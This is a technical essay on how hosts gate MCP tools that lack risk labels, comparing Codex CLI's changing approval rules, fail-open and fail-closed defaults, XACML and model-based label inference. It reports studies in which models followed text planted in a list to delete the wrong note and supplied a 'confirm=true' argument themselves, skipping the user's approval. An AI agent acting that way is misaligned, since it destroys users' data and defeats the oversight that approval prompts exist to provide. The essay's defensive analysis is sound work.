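However, the library's usual function for creating a tool fills in the four MCP defaults, and authors can then change one hint at a time with helper functions that the same fix introduced. If an author sets only `readOnlyHint` to true, the server sends `readOnlyHint: true` together with `destructiveHint: true`, which looks contradictory. Any host that checks for "destructive" first will prompt for the lookup. Dumbris's MCPProxy would presumably put the tool in its most restrictive class, which it gives to tools explicitly labelled destructive. A researcher who counted labels in servers' replies would also count this tool as fully labelled,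 although its author had set only one hint.

Users may already have seen the effects of a combination like this, though the evidence is weak. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, a developer reported that ChatGPT had begun asking a client's staff to approve tools labelled read-only. Another user's similar prompts stopped after they set `destructiveHint` to false on the read-only tool, deleted the server from ChatGPT and added it again. This would make sense if ChatGPT had been treating the missing hint as true, but reconnecting the server may have been enough. The first developer had also tried other labels without reliable success, and described the prompts as haphazard.

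Keeping the value missing is only part of the remedy because, as in Gemini CLI, a rule that looks for a value skips tools without one. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes the same problem for a call's arguments. In its policy language, a rule that permits a call only when an argument has a certain value doesn't match if the argument is missing, so the call "falls to default deny". A rule that forbids a call on the same kind of condition doesn't match either, so it doesn't block the call. The host still needs a default, which the gate should apply after the rules have used whatever the author declared.

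### The complaint that approval becomes all or nothing

Some developers of agent software argue that missing labels leave users with two bad options. StackOne writes that every tool "arrives looking identical" and approval "collapses to all-or-nothing". A user can approve everything, which makes the check a formality, or block every write, which stops the agent from doing its work. Dumbris similarly writes that agents either ask for confirmation on every call or ignore labels and trust every tool equally.

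Both have a commercial reason to describe the problem this way. StackOne sells connectors that come with labels, and Dumbris's article promotes MCPProxy as a way to turn labels into permissions. Neither gives data on how often users end up in this position.

The arithmetic supports them for a server with no labels, where the example gives either 50 prompts or none. But their account leaves out other ways to distinguish tools, and approval is all or nothing only for a gate that depends entirely on labels. A goose user can set `helm_list` to Always Allow and `helm_uninstall` to Ask Before whether or not either tool has a label. The user reads the tools' names and supplies the missing information by hand, which is practical for a server with ten tools but tedious for an agent connected to hundreds.

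Buying a product that reads labels doesn't solve the problem on its own either. MCPProxy puts every unlabelled tool in one class, so it treats a lookup and a deletion on an unlabelled server the same way. StackOne's approach adds information, but only for the tools StackOne supplies.

### Harm that an uninformative gate can still prevent

The earlier defence of confirmation prompts also applies here. A person asked to confirm all 50 calls will be asked about the deletion and can refuse it, even though its label did not distinguish it from the others.

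On the earlier figures (5,000 dollars for a wrong deletion, 1 deletion in 100 wrong, 10 cents a prompt), the session's one deletion has an expected cost of 50 dollars if nobody checks it. A person who catches 70 per cent of wrong deletions reduces that by 35 dollars. The prompts cost 5 dollars under the worst-case default, which leaves a net gain of 30 dollars, and 10 cents under the narrow rule with correct labels, which leaves 34.90 dollars.

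On these figures, most of the gain comes from erring toward asking, and correct labels add only $4.90. The worst-case default at least breaks even if the person catches 10 per cent or more of wrong deletions. An owner who can't get labels would do better to have the host ask about everything than about nothing.

The calculation assumes that the person is equally alert under both rules. Suppose instead that they catch the deletion 70 per cent of the time when it is the only prompt, but 20 per cent of the time when it is one of 50. The worst-case default then prevents 10 dollars of loss and costs 5 dollars, for a net gain of 5 dollars, compared with 34.90 dollars with correct labels. So how much harm an uninformative default does depends mostly on how people respond to a long run of prompts about harmless calls. Labels don't currently help people spot the deletion, since according to the Model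 Context Protocol project no MCP host shows a tool's labels in its approval prompts.

Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools from a sample of MCP servers with 25 open-source applications to estimate the effect of a stricter default. They found that in 60.7 per cent of the pairs, the tool would run without any enforced human approval. If every application prompted unless a tool's label marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4 per cent, though users would also see many more prompts about harmless tools. Many of the destructive tools in the sample had no labels, so much of the improvement would come from treating unlabelled tools as destructive. The estimate doesn't account for users who approve prompts without reading them.

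In an unattended run, nobody is present to tell a lookup from a deletion. If an agent makes 50 calls to an unlabelled server and 42 of them are reads, a fail-closed gate refuses all 50, which has the same effect as disconnecting the server. An owner who needs the agent to work overnight must either learn what each call does from another source or let unlabelled calls run and limit the damage they can do.

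## Letting unlabelled actions run within other limits

Defenders of a fail-open default argue that other limits keep the damage small even when an unlabelled tool is unsafe: the user chose which servers to install, the operating system restricts what a program can touch, and each credential permits only certain operations. These limits work the same way whether a label is true, false or missing. In the earlier calculation, they reduce L, the loss from a harmful call. Asking a person achieves nothing in an unattended run, because c, the chance that someone catches the harm, is zero.

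### Installation as an act of trust

A person who adds a server to a host makes several decisions before the first tool call. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, they write an entry in a configuration file. OpenAI's *示例配置* ("sample configuration") shows that an entry can include the command that starts the server, the access tokens to give it, and lists of tools to allow or leave out. A server started this way runs on the user's own machine. Unless something confines it, a malicious server could delete files as soon as it started, so asking the user to approve calls to its unlabelled tools would protect very little.

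Under MCP's rules, a host should rely on a label only if it comes from a trusted server. A missing label is then an omission by a trusted developer. If a host will run `helm_list` because that developer labelled it read-only, it seems odd to block the developer's other tools because the developer forgot a line of code.

But a model can misuse an honest developer's tools. Yao and colleagues assume an honest server and an honest host, yet models in their experiment still deleted the wrong notes because they followed text planted in a list. The honest developer of an unlabelled `helm_uninstall` tool can't know whether the user wants a particular deletion.

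Servers also keep changing after installation. The list of allowed tools helps because a tool added in a later release isn't on the list, so the agent can't call it.

### Sandboxes and unlabelled commands

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's sandbox mode determines what it can technically do when it runs a command, and its approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which by default blocks network access and lets commands write only to the project's folder and temporary folders. The project's `.git` folder, which normally holds the saved history, is read-only, so a command that deleted every source file would leave the saved versions intact.

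Codex already runs shell commands without risk labels, even `rm`, which deletes files. In the usual preset, it runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks when a command needs to write elsewhere or use the network. Whether it asks depends on what the command tries to do, so no developer has to describe the command in advance, and a false description wouldn't get around the sandbox.

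A host can treat MCP servers in the same way. VS Code, for example, skips its approval prompts for servers that run in a sandbox, according to Yao and colleagues. This works well for unlabelled tools that work on local files. Nobody has to approve each call, and if a formatting tool garbles a file in a sandboxed copy of a project, the owner can restore it.

### Leaving approval to the application's developer

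The developers of a toolkit, or SDK, can't easily judge when to prompt. Unlike the application's developer, they don't know whether the application will be a chat program, which can show a question on the screen, or a job that runs at 3 a.m. with nobody watching. None of the 16 SDKs that Yao and colleagues examined has an approval step by default, but 12 let application developers add one. Seven have a dedicated approval option, and five have a general hook that runs code before each call.

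This arrangement fails if each part of the system relies on another to confirm the action. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Other servers try to ask the user through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, but many hosts don't support it. In a sample of 1,000 server repositories, Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 38 of them refuse to act and 30 go ahead. The other 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true`.

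That kind of confirmation does little to limit an agent. Yao and colleagues tried their planted deletion on a server that required the argument. The models supplied it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts when the planted text didn't mention the argument, and they did so in 172 of 175 when it did. When the user had asked for the deletion, one model supplied the confirmation on its first call, without consulting the user, in 135 of 160 runs.

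Saltzer and Schroeder would expect the developer of a fail-open design to show that the danger is handled elsewhere. A host developer who relies on servers to ask the user can't show this if the servers' developers are relying on hosts to ask.

### How Codex CLI's rule changed in 2026

In early 2026, Codex CLI ran unlabelled tools without asking. By spring it was sending them for approval, and calls began to fail for users who ran it unattended.

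The approval check originally covered only the apps that OpenAI connects to Codex. On 19 February, a change extended it to servers that users add themselves, "when tool annotations indicate side effects", according to *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex repository.

At that point, the check considered only hints that a tool's author had set. Codex required approval when `readOnlyHint` was false and either `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint` was true. A tool with no hints didn't meet these conditions, so it ran without approval, contrary to MCP's defaults. A tool also ran without approval if its author set `destructiveHint` to true but left `readOnlyHint` unset. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, a further change that month, fixed the second case by requiring approval whenever `destructiveHint` was true, but tools with no hints still ran without it.

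By April, Codex required approval for calls to unlabelled tools. In an unattended run, with no user to approve or cancel the call, it failed with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call". Pull request 16632, a proposed change to the Codex repository, would have let tools with missing or empty labels skip approval. It waited for a security review and was closed in May without being merged.

In July, OpenAI added a stricter option called `writes`. *The Writes Mode*, an independent guide to the feature, dates the code change to 7 July, and the *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (2026) dates the release to 9 July. In this mode, Codex asks for approval before using any tool that isn't labelled read-only. It also doesn't save approvals, so a user who approves one deletion is asked again before the next.

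Accounts differ on what the ordinary `auto` mode now does with an unlabelled tool. According to a table in *The Writes Mode*, the tool runs. OpenAI's documentation, as of May, could be read the same way, because it describes approval for app tools that "advertise side effects", and an unlabelled tool advertises none. Both descriptions fit the February rule.

Yao and colleagues traced the code for their November paper and found a different rule. By default, Codex asks for approval unless a tool's labels mark it as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. An unlabelled tool doesn't meet these conditions, so Codex asks. The April pull request supports this reading, since there would have been no reason to exempt unlabelled tools if they were already running without approval. The code is better evidence than a guide's summary of it, so the ordinary mode now appears to fail closed.

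The table applies each version of the rule to the same sets of hints.

| Hints set by the author | Before the February fix | After the February fix | Default in November | `writes` mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only false | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Destructive true | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only false, destructive true | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
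| Read-only true, destructive true | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Destructive false, open-world false | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Read-only true, destructive false | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

In February, a tool ran without a prompt even if its author had declared only that it modified things. By November, the default differed from `writes` only in the row for tools that add things without reaching the outside world. The `writes` mode therefore changes less for unlabelled tools than the guide suggests.

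### Unattended runs, where "ask" becomes "refuse"

The choice between these rules affects how many prompts a person at the keyboard sees. If nobody is there to answer, Codex refuses any call it would otherwise have asked about, so the choice determines whether an unlabelled tool works at all.

A developer described this kind of failure on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls*. They had set Codex never to ask for approval, and it cancelled calls to their own server and a search of OpenAI's developer documentation. This happened in both the read-only sandbox and the one that allows writing to the project folder. The developer's tool worked when they called the server directly and when they ran Codex with full access. The post doesn't give the tools' labels, so missing labels are a plausible but unconfirmed cause. The developer also complained about the error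 message and wanted Codex to report any permission problem.

The developer tried three sandbox settings, and the tool ran only with full access, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI labels that setting dangerous and doesn't recommend it. The calls failed in the read-only sandbox with approvals turned off, the combination that OpenAI's documentation lists for automated jobs. The best practical argument for a fail-open default is probably that if a strict rule about labels blocks harmless work, people may turn off a protection that doesn't need labels.

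A better option is for owners to approve particular servers or tools in advance. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* documents an approval setting that applies to a whole server or to one tool, with the values `auto`, `prompt` and `approve`. An owner could set `approve` for a documentation server, so that its unlabelled search tool runs overnight, while Codex continues to refuse unlabelled tools on other servers. This takes one line of configuration, written by someone who knows what the server is for. Pull request 16632 would have exempted unlabelled tools on every server, including those whose owners had never considered the question.

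A second model can also review requests in the person's place. With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent handles approval requests that would otherwise wait for a user, including those triggered by a tool's labels. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. But the feature applies only when the approval policy allows such requests, so it wouldn't help a run configured never to request approval. *The Writes Mode* recommends that setting for automated jobs, together with `auto` for tools, on the assumption that `auto` runs unlabelled tools. Under the rule that Yao and colleagues found, Codex would block those tools.

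Whether to refuse or run an unlabelled action depends on the value of the work as well as the danger. Suppose an overnight job is worth 20 dollars and needs 10 calls to an unlabelled server. Refusing the calls loses the 20 dollars. With the earlier figures of 1 harmful call in 10,000 and a 5,000-dollar loss from each, running all 10 has an expected cost of 5 dollars, so letting them run is better.

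Now suppose that on 1 night in 100 the job reads a planted instruction, and that the model carries it out half the time, about the rate for the four models that deleted the wrong note in the study by Yao and colleagues. That raises the expected cost by 25 dollars to 30 dollars, and refusing the calls becomes better. If a restricted credential then cuts the loss from a harmful call to 500 dollars, the expected cost falls to 3 dollars, and running the calls is better again. The case for failing open therefore depends heavily on whether the other limits reduce the loss.

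### A policy service that records what it let through

Oathpost, the policy system in *No Decision Without a Record*, handles a missing decision rather than a missing label. Under its default setting, `open_with_alert`, the agent's software waits two seconds for a decision. If none arrives, it writes a marker to disk to record this, then runs the call.

The marker partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that a mistaken permission goes unnoticed, because the owner can see in the morning which calls nobody checked. A host could keep the same kind of record for unlabelled tools. The owner can delete an unwanted note the agent created overnight, but if the agent called `helm_uninstall` on the payroll system, the marker only helps explain why the system is gone.

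The paper reports tests of both fail modes during deliberate crashes of the service or the databases it relies on. Over 17,810 calls, roles set to enforce their rules and fail closed never ran a call without a recorded approval. Roles that only monitored calls used `open_with_alert`, and every call they ran left a decision or a marker. The tests didn't cover enforcing roles that still have the shipped setting, and such a role could run a call that its rules would forbid.

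Such a role could also fail open without a crash. Each worker in the service handles at most 64 requests at once and rejects any more. Once the agent's software runs out of retries, it treats the rejection like an outage, so calls could start to run unchecked when agents are busiest.

In Oathpost, a role can make its organisation's default stricter but never looser, so an organisation that chooses `closed` for everyone can't exempt one harmless overnight job. One that keeps the open default has to remember to set `closed` for each role that needs it. Codex's per-server setting is more flexible, because an owner can loosen the rule for a server where it is too strict.

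### Valid requests to remote services

A sandbox limits what a program can do to the machine it runs on, but `helm_uninstall` deletes an application on a separate cluster. The server sends the cluster a valid request with the user's credentials, and no local files change. A network rule that lets the server contact the cluster for `helm_list` also lets it send the deletion request.

In Codex, the network rules for commands don't cover MCP servers. Web search, apps, connectors and MCP servers "use separate controls", according to a note in OpenAI's sample configuration. The sandbox is therefore a much weaker reason to run an unlabelled MCP tool than to run an unlabelled shell command. OpenAI evidently doesn't consider the sandbox sufficient for MCP tools, since Codex always asks about a tool labelled destructive, according to its documentation.

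Credentials inside a sandbox can be at risk too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's own credentials. Anyone who receives those credentials can use them from another machine, where the container's limits don't apply. The cloud version of Codex reduces this risk by removing configured secrets before the agent starts work.

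The most useful limits on a remote service are those on the credential. If a server's token permits only reading, the cluster rejects any deletion, however the tool is labelled. This also protects against mistakes by the host. But an agent whose job is to remove old test applications needs a credential that can delete, and that credential may also let it delete the payroll system. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep the test applications and the payroll system in separate parts of the cluster and give the agent access only to the part with the test applications.

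Otherwise, the owner can restrict which tools the agent may call. OpenAI's sample configuration includes a GitHub server that allows `list_issues` and denies `delete_issue`. Such lists work without labels, but somebody has to decide which tools go on them. An owner who denies `delete_issue` has probably inferred from its name the information a label would have provided.

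## Keeping "unknown" separate and working out the label

Software can infer risk from a tool's name, as an owner does when denying `delete_issue`. A host that finds no label on a tool can record the value as unknown and look for other evidence, such as the tool's name, description or code, or the arguments of the call. It then applies a cautious rule only to the calls it still can't classify. On an unlabelled server, such a host can run `helm_list` but ask before running `helm_uninstall`, whereas a worst-case or permissive default would treat both calls the same way.

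Guessing is a poor substitute for admitting that something is unknown. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice and receives no confirmation. If the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded and closes the order, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, the refund may be for a payment that never happened. The agent can avoid all three errors by waiting, checking with the payment service or telling a person.

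In this example, the outcome of a call is unknown, but Trofimov and Novikov extend the reasoning to the properties of tools. They want the interface between agents and tools to distinguish established, assumed and unknown properties, because acting on an assumption is itself a way of failing.

Storing an unknown value is easy. In Puppeteer, a library for controlling web browsers, the *WebMCPAnnotation interface* has an optional true-or-false `readOnly` hint with no default, so a missing hint can stay missing. Deciding what a gate should do with an unknown value is harder, and an older access-control standard covers this in detail.

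### One request through XACML

XACML is a language for writing access rules, published by the standards body OASIS. It divides the gate into a decision point, which evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which carries out the result. In version 3.0, the decision point can return four answers:

- **Permit**: the request may go ahead.
- **Deny**: the request may not go ahead.
- **NotApplicable**: no rule covers the request.
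- **Indeterminate**: the decision point could not evaluate the request, for example because information was missing.

In XACML, an attribute is a piece of information about a request. Whoever writes a rule sets `MustBePresent` for each attribute the rule uses. If it is false and the attribute is missing, a rule that looks for a particular value doesn't match and has no effect. If it is true, the missing attribute makes the rule Indeterminate.

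Suppose a host passes MCP's hints to XACML as attributes, with `MustBePresent` set to true. It has one rule that permits a call if `readOnlyHint` is true and another that denies a call if `destructiveHint` is true. It combines them with an algorithm called "deny-overrides", which gives denials priority. An agent now calls an unlabelled `helm_list`:

1. The decision point looks for `readOnlyHint` and finds nothing. It records the permit rule as Indeterminate{P}, meaning that the rule could have produced Permit but not Deny.
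2. It looks for `destructiveHint`, finds nothing, and records the deny rule as Indeterminate{D}.
3. Deny-overrides combines these into Indeterminate{DP}, because either answer was possible.
4. The decision point returns a plain Indeterminate. It can add a status code for a missing attribute and name the two hints it needs.
5. The host examines the tool's code and finds that it only reads. The enforcement point resubmits the request with `readOnlyHint` true and `destructiveHint` false.
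6. The permit rule now produces Permit and the deny rule is NotApplicable, so the combined answer is Permit and the call runs.

The resubmissions have to end because the decision point must not name an attribute that the request already supplied. It eventually has to return Permit, Deny or an Indeterminate with some other cause.

OASIS also defines algorithms that never return Indeterminate. "Deny-unless-permit" returns Deny unless some rule produces Permit, and "permit-unless-deny" does the reverse. The table shows what three algorithms return for the same two rules.

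| Hints the host supplies for `helm_list` | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
| Read-only true | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| Read-only true, destructive false | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Read-only true, destructive true | Deny | Permit | Deny |

With no hints, deny-unless-permit refuses the action and permit-unless-deny allows it. Only deny-overrides returns a result that shows the host that more information might settle the matter. The last row shows what happens if the tool's author declares only `readOnlyHint` and the host fills in MCP's default for `destructiveHint` too early. Deny-overrides then returns a refusal instead of a result the host could have resolved.

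Someone still has to choose a default for cases that remain unresolved. In XACML, a "deny-biased" enforcement point blocks a request unless the decision is Permit, while a "permit-biased" one allows it unless the decision is Deny. Either may consult another decision point or resubmit the request before acting. XACML has no "ask the user" decision, but a host could ask the user after the search for evidence has failed.

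OASIS warns about rules that permit access unless something bad is known, such as a policy that lets people in unless they are a credit risk. If the decision point can't find out whether someone is a credit risk, that person may get in, and some people may be able to withhold the information deliberately. A host that runs every tool not marked destructive has the same weakness, because a malicious server can simply leave out the destructive hint.

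### The unknown value in gRPC

gRPC is a system for calling functions on other computers. Developers usually describe the functions in Protocol Buffers, a language from Google, which lets them state whether a function is safe to repeat. The option has three values: `NO_SIDE_EFFECTS`, `IDEMPOTENT` and `IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN`. Google makes the last of these the default, so a function that nobody has classified counts as unknown.

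Software that sends these calls over the web may use the GET method for functions without side effects and PUT for idempotent ones. The default is POST, which web software generally doesn't repeat automatically, so an unclassified function is handled cautiously without being mislabeled. A developer can later search for functions still marked unknown and classify them.

However, the option has no setting for a function that its author knows is unsafe to repeat. That function has to stay at `IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN`, along with the functions nobody has considered. MCP's hints can record the difference, because an author can set `idempotentHint` to false or leave it out. An explicit unknown value helps a gate only if authors can also declare an action unsafe.

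### Evidence from names and code

The easiest evidence to use is a verb in the tool's name. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module* documents a function that infers hints from tool names. It treats "show", "list", "get", "read", "search", "find" and "query" as signs of a read-only tool, and "set", "update" and "configure" as signs of an idempotent one. It treats words such as "memory", "session" and "local" as signs that a tool has no contact with the outside world.

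By these rules, `helm_list` is read-only, which is correct. But tool names are short, and authors choose them for convenience. The name `get_and_clear_queue` contains "get", but the tool also deletes something.

PraisonAI also stores hints in true-or-false fields and sends them to hosts as MCP annotations. If a developer copies an inferred value into those fields, the host receives a guess that looks like a declaration. A host that infers values itself should therefore record where each value came from.

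The code is better evidence because it determines what the tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built a checker that finds mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code. It starts with the function behind a tool, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and collects sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares the result with the description. The checker doesn't write risk labels, but a host inferring a label from code would have to collect much the same information.

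The model's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Shi and colleagues asked whether a tool's description and code were consistent, the model found only 47 per cent of the real mismatches in a test of 400 tools. When they asked it to look for inconsistencies, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false. The finished checker uses both prompts and a third to settle disagreements. Of the mismatches it reported, 96.00 per cent were real, and it found 97.46 per cent of the real ones.

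That last figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the checker had already flagged half of the 400 test tools, whereas it flagged only 11 per cent of all 17,030 tools with a description. It missed 5 mismatches among the 200 test tools it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among all 15,123 tools it passed, and found about 83 per cent of all mismatches.

Software can also run a tool in a sandbox and monitor what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested both this method and reading the code on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code identified both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while running the servers identified all nine. The test was small, and a sandboxed run shows only what the tool does with the inputs it receives, so it could easily miss a deletion that happens only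 on the last day of the month.

A host can use these methods only if it has the program. Trofimov and Novikov found 18,688 servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026, and about half of them offered a remote endpoint. A host that connects to a server over the network doesn't need a copy of the server's code and may have no way to get one.

### A tool that runs any SQL

Even complete knowledge of the code doesn't always produce a useful label. A tool named `query` that runs any SQL database command it receives can look up a customer's name or delete every customer, depending on the argument. An honest author has to label it destructive, and the gate then requires confirmation for every lookup. PraisonAI's verb-based rule makes the opposite mistake and treats the tool as read-only, because "query" is on its list of read-only words.

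The gate can instead inspect the SQL in each call. The table shows what a host would do if it ran reads and asked about everything else.

| SQL in the call | Label inferred from the name | Honest label on the tool | Inspection of the SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM customers` | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| `DELETE FROM customers` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `CALL monthly_cleanup()` | Runs | Asks | Asks, effect unknown |

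The last call runs a stored database procedure, and its effect depends on code the gate may never have read. The gate can label the other two calls by inspecting their arguments, but this one remains unknown.

The inspection has to be thorough, because a gate that only looks for the word `SELECT` can let a deletion run. In a PostgreSQL database, a statement can begin with `WITH`, delete rows in the middle and end with a `SELECT` that counts them. A safer check allows only the forms it recognises as reads and treats the rest as unknown. A read-only database account would also block any deletion that the gate missed.

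Nuri's advice to split a tool with mixed effects into one for lookups and one for changes would help here too. But only the server's author can split the tool, and an author who left it unlabelled may not be paying much attention to risk.

### Yan's mapper

Labeling tools with a language model can use more evidence than matching their names against a list of verbs, because the model can also read each tool's description. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and labels the server's tools this way. When the server sends its list of tools, claude-sonnet-5 reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments. It assigns one or more actions, such as read, delete, send or spend, and records whether the tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anyone besides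 the user. The program saves these labels and applies the user's rules to them when the agent makes a call.

To test the mapper, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled them independently and agreed closely. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and held out the other 100 for testing. The mapper produced exactly the same set of actions as the people for 69.0 per cent of the held-out tools. It got the main action right for 90.0 per cent, though this measure ignores missing or extra secondary actions.

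Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools. The model's exact score is slightly higher here because the set includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions.

| Method | Exact set of actions | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the name, description and arguments | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin category | 16.7% | 75.8% |
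| Labels copied from the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Matching action words got the main action wrong about twice as often as the model did. Copying from the most similar tool did worst on this measure, perhaps because a single word can separate the description of a tool that creates a record from that of one that deletes it.

The people who supplied the reference labels saw only the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and didn't run the tools or read their code. The scores therefore measure how well the model agrees with a careful human reader of the same text, and are only weak evidence of how often that text is true.

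For a gate, the more important error is when the mapper labels a dangerous tool as something else. Yan simulated a user who sets each kind of action to "never" in turn. The mapper failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others.

The program prompts the user if no rule covers the tool, the model's output is invalid, the model can't be reached, or the model's stated confidence is below 0.6. With the confidence check, the share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell from 14 to 11 per cent, while unnecessary prompts rose from 4 to 7 per cent.

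The mapper was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan had it label 10 clear tools and 10 difficult ones ten times each, without reusing saved labels. The clear tools received the same labels every time, but 5 of the difficult ones received different actions on different runs. In normal use the program saves the labels from the first run, so two users with identical rules could get different treatment for the same tool if their first runs produced different labels.

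Even a mapper with these faults could be worth having. In the earlier session of 50 calls, asking about every call gave a net gain of 30 dollars if the person stayed alert, and 5 dollars if so many prompts made them careless. Suppose Yan's mapper, with its fallback, flags the deletion 89 per cent of the time and prompts for 7 per cent of the other 49 calls. The person then sees about four prompts. If they catch 70 per cent of the wrong deletions it flags, the net gain is about 30.70 dollars.

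That is about as good as asking an alert person about everything, and six times as good as asking a careless one. Correct labels would add about 4 dollars more. But the estimate applies error rates for tools to individual calls and assumes nobody is trying to fool the mapper.

### Evidence supplied by the server

Everything the mapper reads comes from the server it is evaluating. A description from an untrusted server deserves no more trust than the server's hints. If a host ignores `readOnlyHint: true` from such a server but runs the tool because a model concluded from its description that it is read-only, a malicious author can get the tool run by writing a false description instead of a false hint.

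The description could also contain instructions to the model that reads it, such as an order to classify the tool as harmless. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions or planted instructions, and concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) object more generally that a defence built on a model gives attackers another target. Their system uses fixed labels and rules to block a call, ask the user or allow it. But they assume the tools come from a trusted SDK, so their system doesn't show how a host should treat an unlabelled tool from an unknown source.

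Inferring a missing label is more promising when the tool's author is honest and merely forgot to add it. Authors have a strong reason to write a description, since the model uses it to choose a tool, and Shi and colleagues found one for 17,030 of the 19,200 tools they extracted. But the checker found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 tools, most often because the description included a feature that the code lacked.

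About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, which matter more to a gate and affected roughly 1 in 36 tools with descriptions. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool whose code also saves the requested city, updates the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. A model that interpreted the description correctly would still label this tool read-only.

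### Confident mistakes

A wrong label can be worse than a missing one. Suppose a tool called `archive_project` copies a project to storage and then deletes the original, but a mapper labels it as a tool that only adds things. A fail-closed host would have asked about every call if the label were missing, but with the inferred label it may run them all without asking. An owner who reviews the tool list also sees no missing label to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of mistaken permission to go unnoticed.

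The fallback helps only if the mapper reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In Yan's test, the model got the main action wrong for 12 of the 120 tools, but its confidence fell below the 0.6 threshold for only 3 tools overall. The check therefore missed at least 9 of the 12 errors. Confidence was generally lower for tools whose labels changed between runs, but some of these were still above the threshold.

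Disagreement between models is another way to detect uncertainty. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the risk of 6,108 tools from 1 to 5, using the tools' names and descriptions. The researchers kept identical ratings and took the median when ratings differed by one level. They reviewed the other 777 tools themselves, about 13 per cent of the total, whereas Yan's confidence threshold sent fewer than 3 per cent of tools to a person.

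Models can agree and still be wrong. A human expert rated 150 of the tools without seeing the existing ratings, and the expert's ratings matched them exactly for 60.0 per cent of the tools and came within one level for 77.3 per cent. The larger disagreements mostly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated more cautiously. One expert's ratings are not a perfect standard, but the models seem to have underestimated risk when descriptions were vague, which is the more dangerous error for a gate.

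A host can demand better evidence that a tool is safe than that it is dangerous. If a tool's name or description suggests that it deletes things, the host can take that at face value, because a mistake only causes an unnecessary prompt. Evidence that a tool is harmless removes a prompt, so it should come from something the server's author doesn't control, such as the host's own inspection of the code or a read-only credential.

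XACML can already express such a rule, because an attribute can name its issuer and a rule can require a particular issuer. The host could permit a call only if its own code checker had issued the read-only attribute, while accepting a destructive attribute from anyone. If only the server claimed that a tool was read-only, XACML would treat the attribute as missing. A tool on a remote server whose code the host can't inspect would therefore remain unknown, even if its description sounded harmless, and the host would still have to ask, refuse or let it run.

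## Requiring a label, and whether developers supply good ones

A host needs a default only because servers can publish tools without labels. If a directory or registry rejected unlabeled tools, the host would never receive one. Each tool's author would have to decide whether the tool deletes anything before anyone could install it.

Labelling a tool takes little work. If it takes a minute, it costs 60 cents at the earlier rate of 36 dollars an hour, the same as six 10-cent prompts. An accurate read-only label on a lookup tool with a thousand users could save that much in minutes.

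A fail-closed default also gives developers a reason to add labels, but the needless prompts go to users, who may never complain to the developer. Rejecting an unlabeled submission directly notifies the developer, the one person who can fix it. This also fits Saltzer and Schroeder's aim of making mistakes easy to notice, because an error message at publication is hard to miss.

### Required tags and an "unsure" value

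Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose that MCP replace its optional hints with required tags. The proposal dates from January. Each tag has a key and a value, and a server would supply at least three kinds:

- what the tool can do, such as read-only, write-only, read-write or execute
- whether the data is sensitive
- whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

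Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the reason to the user's colleagues. Under the proposal, the appointment's title could be tagged "private", and a program outside the agent would keep private data from reaching any tool tagged as writing to the outside world.

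A tag can also have the value "unsure". Doshi and colleagues use it for a tag that records whether data identifies a person, where it can trigger a confirmation prompt. "Unsure" is more informative than a missing hint, because the tool's author has considered the question and couldn't settle it. It is the accurate answer for a tool that runs any SQL query, since the author can't know in advance whether a result will contain somebody's address.

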